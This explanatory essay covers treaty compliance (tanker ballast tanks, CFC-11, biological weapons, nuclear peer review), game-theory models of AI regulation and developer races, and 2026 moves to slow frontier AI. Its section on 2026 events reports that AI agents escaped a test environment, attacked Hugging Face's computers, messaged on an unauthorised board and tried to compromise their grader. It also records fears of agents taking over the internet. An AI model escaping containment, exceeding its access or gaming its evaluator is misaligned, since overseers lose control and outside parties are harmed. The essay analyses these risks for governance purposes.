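After unloading, tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and crews pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. An average tanker could lose 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell (1995) in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

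Starting in 1954, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge. Over the next 25 years, actual discharges were three to more than thirty times the legal limit. A crew could pump out its tanks at night, far from land, and even if someone found the oil, it was hard to prove which ship had left it.

In 1978 governments also agreed to require separate tanks for seawater ballast. The water in these tanks never touches the oil, so the crew has no oily ballast to pump out. The tanks took up cargo space and made ships more expensive, so owners had good reason to avoid them, but almost all owners complied.

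The comparison in *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) is unusually informative because the two rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both were expensive to follow. So differences between the states that signed can't easily explain why owners followed one rule and broke the other.

An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, and they remain in place after the inspector leaves. An owner who wanted to leave them out also needed a shipyard to build the ship, a private classification society to certify it, and an insurer to cover it, which was unlikely without the proper certificates. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked its pollution certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, much more than the usual fines for illegal discharges.

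Both sides of the debate cite this case as support. Those who favour managing compliance over enforcing it point to how visible the equipment is, while Downs and colleagues point to the threat of detention. The two worked together, since ports could detain ships only because they could see which ones broke the rule. Owners also had reason to take the threat seriously, because a port loses very little by detaining a ship, whereas a state would lose more by abandoning a whole treaty.

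### Ozone and the missing CFC-11

CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out and helped poorer ones comply. Members had to stop trading in CFCs with countries that refused to join, so an outsider risked losing its suppliers and customers. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and those countries also had more time to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made the cuts cheaper than many had feared.

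Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In the mid-1990s, Downs and colleagues used the protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They noted that most of the early reductions came before it took effect, and quoted Barrett's view that it might not have brought much more benefit than countries acting separately. This was a reasonable reading of the first few years, when rich countries made most of the cuts. It fits the later period less well, because developing countries' use of CFCs had been growing and many of these countries needed money and technology to stop. But the protocol's trade limits and payments would probably have achieved much less without substitutes for the chemicals.

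The protocol banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. No country had reported any new production.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace the rise in CFC-11 emissions. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

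The Chinese government inspected factories and raided illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China were back below their 2008–2012 level, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in one year.

Each side of the debate can explain part of this. The producers knowingly broke the law for profit, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The Chinese state, however, seems to have failed to police thousands of small firms, the kind of weakness that Chayes and Chayes emphasise. The protocol's system of national reports missed the problem. Scientists found it because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and their instruments happened to be downwind. They could not locate the rest of the increase with the same confidence, because large parts of the world had no monitoring stations nearby.

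### A secret weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so American compliance is weak evidence that the convention changed anything.

The Soviet Union signed the convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons based on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases. Many of these people worked at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik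 in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A member could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet government therefore risked little by cheating, and it may have suspected that the Americans were cheating too. If it did, the lack of inspections also hurt the convention because an honest member had no way to prove it was complying.

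Inspections might not have prevented cheating. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and it can quickly destroy a bacterial culture. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Even so, inspectors would have made a programme with tens of thousands of workers harder to hide, and without any inspections, large-scale cheating was unusually safe.

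### Peer review between nuclear regulators

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members agree to general principles, such as keeping the regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years each country writes a report on its own safety, answers written questions from the others and defends the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspections or penalties.

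This resembles the peer pressure among American nuclear operators but is much weaker. INPO's teams inspect the plants, while reviewers under the convention mostly have to rely on what a government knows and chooses to write.

Japan took part in these reviews for years before the Fukushima accident. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but the plant was prepared for waves of only about 6 metres. TEPCO did not give the Japanese regulator this figure until four days before the tsunami of March 2011. Foreign reviewers had little chance of finding a danger that the operator had kept from its own government, though harder questions about the regulator's independence might have helped.

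After the accident, Switzerland proposed a binding requirement to design new reactors to prevent large, long-lasting contamination, and to apply the same goal when upgrading old ones. The United States, Russia and other countries opposed amending the treaty. In 2015 members adopted the goals in a declaration that is not legally binding. Barrett's model predicts this kind of result, since the countries with the most old reactors had the most to lose from a demanding rule and could refuse it.

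The reviews may still do some good, because they give regulators a regular chance to learn from one another, and a weak regulator can use foreign criticism to ask its own government for more staff or money. But a member can attend every meeting and answer every question while still running a dangerous plant, and nobody has shown how much safer the reviews have made reactors.

### What the successful rules had in common

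The rules on tanker equipment and CFCs succeeded partly because outsiders could find violations without relying on the violator's honesty. Port inspectors could see a ship's tanks, and scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air. Both the tanks and the CFC-11 levels were closely tied to the harm. Under the nuclear convention, other governments can easily tell whether a country has sent its report, but sending one is poor evidence that its reactors are safe. Proposed international agreements on AI would also need something outsiders can check and a developer can't easily hide.

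Both rules also included penalties that were easy to impose. A port could detain a ship without asking other governments, and countries that had already decided to give up CFCs lost little by refusing to trade them with countries outside the treaty. A penalty is nearly useless against a powerful state that can block it, as the permanent members of the Security Council can with their vetoes.

Low costs also help compliance but aren't essential. Substitutes and payments made the Montreal Protocol much easier to comply with, whereas tanker owners complied even though they had to pay for their new tanks. These are only a few cases, and except in Mitchell's comparison of the two tanker rules, many other differences between the cases could explain the results.

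Whether exposure stops cheating also depends on who is cheating. Public exposure helped to end most of the illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China because private firms were responsible, and the government could close them without giving up anything it valued. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the Soviet state itself was running the biological weapons programme, which continued for at least another decade.

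## Models of developers, users and regulators who depend on one another

Port inspectors made tanker owners fit separate ballast tanks, and guards made Valencia's farmers wait their turn for irrigation water. But inspection takes effort, and an inspector who skips it may escape notice for years, so inspectors need a reason to do their job. In AI, this problem is circular because developers earn money only if people use their systems, users rely on regulators to keep those systems safe, and regulators may be funded by taxes on the systems people buy.

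*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to model how developers, users and regulators depend on one another. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads when people copy others who are doing better. It does not assume that people are fully rational or know everything.

### Three populations

Each game brings together one user, one developer and one regulator, picked at random from three large populations. The user decides whether to adopt the developer's AI system, the developer decides whether to comply with the safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them.

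A safe system is worth 4 to its user, and an unsafe one is worth a fraction ε of that, which can be negative if the system does harm. The developer earns 4 from the sale either way, and complying costs it c_P = 0.5. The regulator receives funding b_R = 4 if the user adopts the system. Enforcement costs the regulator c_R = 0.5, and punishing a violator costs the regulator another v = 0.5 and the violator u = 1.5. The table shows each player's payoff if the user adopts, with ε = −0.1.

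| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Violates | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user does not adopt, nobody earns anything, but a developer that complies and a regulator that enforces still each lose 0.5.

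From time to time, a member of the population compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that member's behaviour. If the other earns D more, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0.1, which Alalawi and colleagues used, a developer that sees another earning 1.5 more copies it 54% of the time. Better-paid behaviour therefore tends to spread, but slowly and partly by chance. In very large populations the effects of chance cancel out, and a behaviour spreads whenever it pays better than the alternative. A few members also try something new at random.

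### Why regulators stop enforcing

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. A developer that complies always pays c_P. In return it avoids the penalty u, but it would only have suffered that penalty if its user adopted and its regulator enforced, which happens with probability x·z. Complying therefore pays if

u·x·z > c_P.

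With a penalty of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, developers comply only if x·z exceeds one third. If every user adopts, more than a third of regulators have to enforce the rules. If 60% of users adopt, about 56% of regulators have to. If fewer than a third of users adopt, developers violate the rules even when every regulator enforces them.

Regulators have no such threshold. A regulator gets the same funding whether it enforces or not, so enforcing only adds costs. It always pays c_R, and it pays v as well when it meets a violator whose system somebody has adopted. Its gain from enforcing is

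−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators who cut corners do better, others copy them, and enforcement disappears. Developers then stop complying. Users keep adopting until only about 9% of developers comply, and then they leave too. If unsafe systems were still of some use to them (ε above zero), they would go on using them. A bigger fine would not help, because no regulator would be left to impose it.

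This shows that writing a penalty into law is not enough if the regulator gains nothing by using it. But it is too gloomy a description of real inspectors, many of whom take pride in their work or fear the scandal that would follow a disaster.

### Rewarding regulators for catching violators

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward for each violator they catch. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by R, the gain from enforcing becomes

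x(1 − y)R − c_R.

In one set of simulations, R was 1.5. At that value, if all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are violating them. As more developers comply, regulators find fewer violators, earn fewer rewards and stop enforcing. Violations then rise until enforcement is worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Tripling R to 4.5 lowers the threshold from a third to a ninth, but no reward of this kind keeps regulators enforcing once every developer complies.

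Unlike these regulators, the guards on Valencia's canals had a reason to patrol even when nobody was stealing water, because they answered to an official the farmers could remove.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

In the second remedy, users know each regulator's record and adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding. If all developers comply, enforcing pays when

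b_R·x > c_R.

With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, this holds as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt. The gain doesn't shrink as violations disappear, so full adoption, compliance and enforcement can last if u is also greater than c_P. Reaching that state is partly an assurance problem, because a regulator with too few users can't cover its costs, and users won't adopt until it enforces.

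The remedy fails if enforcement is too expensive. When Alalawi and colleagues raised its cost to 5, above the funding of 4, regulators lost money even when every user took part. Careful users then avoided all AI, including systems that would have been somewhat useful to them.

For this to work outside the model, users have to know which regulator checked which system and how well that regulator does its job. Alalawi and colleagues suggest a public register of AI models. Users also have to be able to do without a badly regulated system, which is hard for an employee whose company has already chosen one. The regulator's income has to fall when users leave, which fits a private auditor better than a government agency funded by parliament. That income also has to cover proper checks, which are expensive for the most advanced models because testing them takes a lot of computing power and experts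 whom developers also want to hire.

Even with all this in place, users may not look, just as some customers of American financial advisers seem not to check their adviser's record. How much real users care about AI safety is a separate question from what would happen if they cared.

A regulator whose funding rises with AI adoption also has a reason to hide bad news about AI. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that the regulator's record is accurate. The Convention on Nuclear Safety includes safeguards against this kind of conflict of interest.

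Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, looked at how users might learn the truth. They added a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate or simply guess. A wrong guess costs a commentator the benefit of being right, b_I, plus some damage to its reputation, c_w. If guesses are wrong with probability p and an investigation costs c_I, investigating pays when

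p(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

If commentators investigate regulators, the good outcome is stable when this condition holds along with the two earlier ones, b_R > c_R and u > c_P. If they investigate developers instead, regulators can be left out of the model. A developer whose violation becomes public loses a sale worth 4, having saved only 0.5 by committing it.

However, Balabanova and colleagues treat p as fixed. If nearly every developer complied, a journalist who called every system safe would nearly always be right and would have little reason to investigate. Investigations would then dwindle, as the reward for catching violators does, because there would be few violators to find.

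In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the payoffs to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and had each model play all three roles. In single-round games, letting users act on the regulator's record made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant. It made Mistral's players less so, and most of their games ended without adoption, compliance or enforcement. Over ten rounds, compliance and enforcement declined among GPT-4o's players but fell and then recovered among Mistral's. Since the choice of language model can reverse the result, these simulations are poor evidence of how people or governments would behave.

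### Users who stop checking

In the second remedy, users can either follow the regulator's record or never adopt. They can't adopt without checking it, though many would probably want to. When most developers comply, a user who ignores the record usually gets a safe system even if the regulator is idle, while one who follows it gets nothing. Checking the record also takes time.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user and a developer who meet ten times. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users adopt without ever checking, some never adopt, and some check every time and leave if the system is unsafe. Others check every time until they see three safe results in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, these trusting users make about 4.75 checks on average instead of 10. A fifth group checks less often after three unsafe results.

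A few users who check whether developers comply can protect everyone else. In most of the simulations, the penalty for a violation was 0.1, while safety cost 0.5. A safe developer earned 3.5 per meeting, and a violator earned 3.9 from users who never checked. Users who checked left a violator after the first meeting, so it averaged 0.39 per meeting from them. Complying therefore earned more as long as more than about 11% of users checked and the rest adopted without checking.

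But each user would rather leave the checking to others, which is the free-rider problem again. When checks cost little, enough users checked, and all developers soon complied. At a cost of 0.5 per check, users checked less once systems were safe, developers then complied less, and users began checking more again, so compliance rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Safe AI persisted at higher checking costs when users learned by trial and error instead of imitation, because some of them kept trying checks.

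Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both easy checking and a penalty larger than the cost of safety. Their model probably understates the risk to trusting users, because each developer in it either always complies or never does. A user in the model can therefore relax after three safe results without much risk. A real developer could comply until its users stopped checking, and then stop complying.

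### Races and pledges

None of these models includes a race between developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) analyses a race between two teams for a large prize. A team that skips precautions moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

Two teams share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe teams work s times as fast, but each loses its winnings in a disaster with probability p. The teams are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when s(1 − p) is below 1. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, that requires a disaster risk above 33%.

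Unsafe behaviour spreads well beyond that point, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. In one race against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival, an unsafe team wins one and a half prizes, while a safe team wins only half a prize. Safe behaviour spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1, which here means a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads.

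Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't solve this, although it often works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By the time the careful team reacts, its rival is already ahead, and whoever is ahead wins the whole prize.

A pledge can help because teams make it before the race begins. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model in which teams can promise each other to be safe. In much of the dangerous middle range, the most successful teams promised, kept the promise if their rival had promised too, and punished a rival that broke it. If a rival refused to promise, these teams raced without precautions from the first step, so refusing brought no advantage.

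Punishment in this model slows both the cheat and the team that punishes. Suppose a cheat moves at speed 1.5 and a safe team at 1. If punishing takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's, the cheat drops to 0.5 and the safe team to 0.7, so the cheat loses the race. If it takes 1 off both, the safe team stops completely while the cheat still moves at 0.5. In that case, some teams make the promise in order to break it. An outside institution can slow cheats instead, so that safe teams don't lose speed by punishing them.

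Han and colleagues suggest that a real developer could slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. It is not obvious that either would slow a large AI company much. A team that never makes the promise faces no punishment, which Han and colleagues count as an advantage because a general ban on unsafe development would hold back innovation when the risk is low.

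People in a laboratory version of the race did respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. Unsafe moves were 1.5 times as fast but raised the winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

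The rival's behaviour mattered more. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe move, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, so another experiment should test the patterns. Language models would be poor substitutes for people in that experiment, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models playing the same race follow more extreme policies than humans do.

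### A few developers, and harm to strangers

The three-population model has many small, identical players, none of whom can change the overall result alone. In practice, only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so each one's conduct matters and a regulator can watch it closely. But a regulator whose income depends on adoption may be afraid to expose a company with half the market, because doing so could halve that income. Most countries also have only one regulator for a given risk, so users can't switch to a better one.

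Complying also costs more in a close race, because the cost includes whatever a developer loses by launching later. If a delay loses it 2 in sales, the total cost of safety rises from 0.5 to 2.5. That is more than the penalty of 1.5, so the developer will violate the rules even if every user adopts and every regulator enforces.

Models with only a few firms give more mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, so a shared danger can restrain them. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities. In another model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed.

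The shared danger restrains these firms because it threatens the firms themselves. AI can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the developer or the user, for example if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues say that AI risk falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone together, and their results depend on this. If each disaster instead did ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, then with the same speeds as before, society would be better off with safe development once the risk exceeded about 3%, instead of 33%. The developers' own incentives wouldn't change, so unsafe behaviour would still spread until the risk reached 78%. This would make it much harder to defend leaving developers free not to make a safety promise.

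Relying on careful users also works less well when an AI system harms people who don't use it. A user who gains 3 units of benefit from an unsafe system has no selfish reason to give it up, even if it does 10 units of harm to others. Sales might not fall even if journalists exposed the danger. A regulator whose funding depends on adoption would then lose money by stopping a popular but dangerous system. To protect outsiders, the regulator needs funding that doesn't depend on how many people use AI, and someone other than the users has to check that it does its job.

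## How far AI developers' interests coincide

Real AI companies differ from one another, unlike the developers in these models. Some lead and others are trying to catch up. Some sell access to their AI models while others publish them, and Nvidia, whose chips run most of the industry's systems, earns money whichever developer leads. A disaster could hurt all of them, but they disagree about which safety rules to have, or whether to have any.

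*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make rival developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Cooperating here means taking adequate precautions, which companies can do while still competing on everything else. A developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same, if everyone gains a lot when all are careful, if it loses little by being careful when its rivals are not, if it gains little by being careless when its rivals are careful, and if everyone suffers when all are careless.

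Their formula for two developers shows how these conditions fit together. A developer receives a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a is 10, b is 2, c is 8 and d is 4. The developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. The table shows how much trust it needs when one of these invented payoffs changes.

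| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| More to gain if both are careful (a = 12) | 33% |
| Less to lose by being careful alone (b = 3) | 33% |
| Less to gain by being careless alone (c = 6) | 33% |
| More to lose if both are careless (d = 3) | 33% |
| More to gain by being careless alone (c = 9.5) | 80% |
| Much more to gain by being careless alone (c = 11) | No amount is enough |

In the last row, a developer gains by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so the assurance problem has become a prisoner's dilemma.

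OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, uses USB connectors as an example of a standard that companies gain little by breaking. A manufacturer that ignores the standard makes plugs that don't fit most devices. AI developers face no similar restraint, because a badly tested model can work with customers' software as well as a thoroughly tested one.

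### The events of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding rules on his own industry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that the US government be able to block dangerous ones, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

In July OpenAI lost control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from a closed environment during a test. Around 95% of them ran on an internal research model. Hundreds attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused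 one type of training, slowed its other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra.

The same month, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a new American body that would examine the strongest models before companies released them. It would need a lot of money for expert staff and computing power, and he expected the industry to provide most of it, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. In late July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

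Then, in early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up AI development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet.

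Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to each company as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, the United States would seek an understanding with China. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports Amodei's view that one or two extra years before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk.

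Three rivals endorsed the essay that day. Altman agreed about the pace and promised to give evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that developers review one another's models before release. Hassabis was more guarded, and thought the direction was correct but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

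On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulatory body (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled it on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. Its proposed tasks are to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

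The companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee this body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without government supervision. The reports don't explain how the authority would punish a member, and they name no developers beyond the three founders. Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, whereas an AI company could presumably stay outside the new authority and keep selling its models. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some news aggregators have described it as already running, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

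### Why a slower pace is hard to agree on

The developers would all gain from more time to make their models safe, so the condition of shared gain is fairly well met. The problem is that a company loses out if it slows down alone and gains if it refuses to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, and both have filed confidentially to go public. A company that slowed alone could lose customers just as it was asking investors for money. Askell and colleagues warned that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small advantage may be enough to take the lead. That advantage matters even more if AI speeds up its own development, since a company with a slightly better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Askell and colleagues also pointed out that fast progress leaves fewer later chances to punish a company that cheats.

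Being first is not always an advantage, because companies that enter a market later can often copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. If this is true of AI, developers gain less by being careless, and the race is less dangerous than it looks. However, the largest developers don't seem to be relying on this.

Trust is easier to improve. Askell and colleagues argued that a company can earn its rivals' trust by showing them what it is doing, and that both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves. Independent evaluators inside each company could provide that information without revealing the company's secrets.

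Evaluators are especially important for an agreement on pace, because outsiders could hardly check compliance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a data centre training a more advanced model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Ballast tanks were easier for port inspectors to check. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably tell the two uses of a data centre apart, but only at companies that let evaluators in.

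### Whether one company's accident would hurt the others

The remaining condition is a shared loss. Trout thinks AI companies face the same danger as nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. Many people already distrust AI, so a catastrophe at one developer could bring tighter rules and lower demand for every developer. In the worst case, the industry might collapse and the public might lose the benefits of AI for a generation. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But chemical firms' share prices have fallen after their rivals' accidents, which suggests that his concern is reasonable.

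The Hugging Face break-in is an early, limited test of how far developers' interests coincide. OpenAI's agents carried it out, but the political blame seems to have spread well beyond OpenAI. Amodei used the break-in to argue that every leading developer should slow down, and the writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that alarm about the agents had merged with existing public anger over data centres.

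Damage from one AI developer's accident may spread less among customers, because a business, unlike a household buying electricity, knows whose AI model it is using and can often switch to another. After an accident at OpenAI, Anthropic could gain customers but also face stricter laws. Share prices can't show which effect was larger for these two companies, because neither was publicly traded in July.

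The loss would also be smaller if governments protected the industry. Trout notes that American administrations of both parties have come to see AI as critical to the economy and national security. After a disaster, a government might therefore support developers with loans and contracts instead of restricting them. Companies have less reason to police one another the more they expect such a rescue.

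Even the prospect of a large shared loss may not make AI developers act before an accident happens. American nuclear operators became liable for one another's accidents in 1975 but set up INPO only after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could be the beginning of such a body for AI but is still very far from resembling INPO.

Disaster could follow even if every developer sincerely wanted to protect the public. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the risk decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe and releasing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23% with five developers and about 64% with twenty. The first company to build a powerful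 system is also likely to have underestimated the danger, since companies that saw it more clearly would have taken longer.

Common goals can't solve this problem because the developers disagree about the facts. Sharing test results would help, and so would requiring several independent judges to approve a release. A body like the Standards Authority could arrange both measures, but they would have little effect on developers outside it.

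### Leaders, followers, open models and chips

A general slowdown could benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell its shares. But the leading company also loses the most if it slows down and its rivals don't. Amodei's position therefore fits both a sincere fear of disaster and a wish to stay ahead.

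Companies further behind might welcome a limit that applied only at the frontier, since it would give them time to catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI so far ahead that others will struggle to reach them. That may help explain why Musk endorsed the slowdown so readily. His proposal for peer review would also give companies like his an early look at the leaders' models.

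The danger for the leaders is that a follower speeds up while they wait. This is one of four possible outcomes in a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, as described by the New Indian Express. In the others, both players pause, both race, or each would prefer to pause but fears that the other won't. The researchers found that the follower stops speeding up when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut off.

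Testing requirements divide the companies differently, by revenue. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on the test, while one with revenue of $200 million spends 10%. The smaller company has good reason to oppose a rule that costs its larger rival relatively little. Amodei's June proposal partly avoids this by covering only models trained with a large amount of computing power, though a small company that hopes to grow would still have to plan for the cost.

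Developers of open-weight models have a more basic objection. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and usually alter it. Amodei wants developers of advanced models to keep their weights secure, and wants the authorities to be able to reverse a dangerous release. A company that sells access through its own computers can meet both requirements. An open-weight developer publishes its weights and can't recall downloaded copies, so these rules would threaten its business model.

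Those rules may be fair, because a release that nobody can undo needs more care beforehand. But they give open-weight developers a reason to resist what closed developers request. Some of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, over which an American standards body would have no authority.

Chip sellers have yet another set of interests. Nvidia's sales depend more on the industry's total spending than on which developer wins. A slower race could reduce that spending, although large-scale safety tests need chips too. Nvidia would also suffer if a catastrophe led governments to close AI companies. But it has an immediate conflict with Anthropic, because Amodei has campaigned for tighter controls on selling chips to China, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

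### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He agrees that AI needs limits, but he objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing them, protected by an antitrust waiver, and everyone else having to accept them.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious for a related reason. In The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he argued that new regulations keep competitors out of a market, and that a company asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption is trying to protect its position. He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later dismissed the industry's exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump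 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, replied that the three companies had already been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver for it. Several legal experts agreed that competitors can work together to prevent a catastrophe, and pointed to official guidance that lets companies share cybersecurity information. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

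This reply works for only some kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw without legal trouble, but agreeing to improve their products more slowly is legally risky because a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. Holland & Knight think existing law only partially protects such an agreement. So Lehane may be right about conversations, while Amodei is right that his second step needs official permission.

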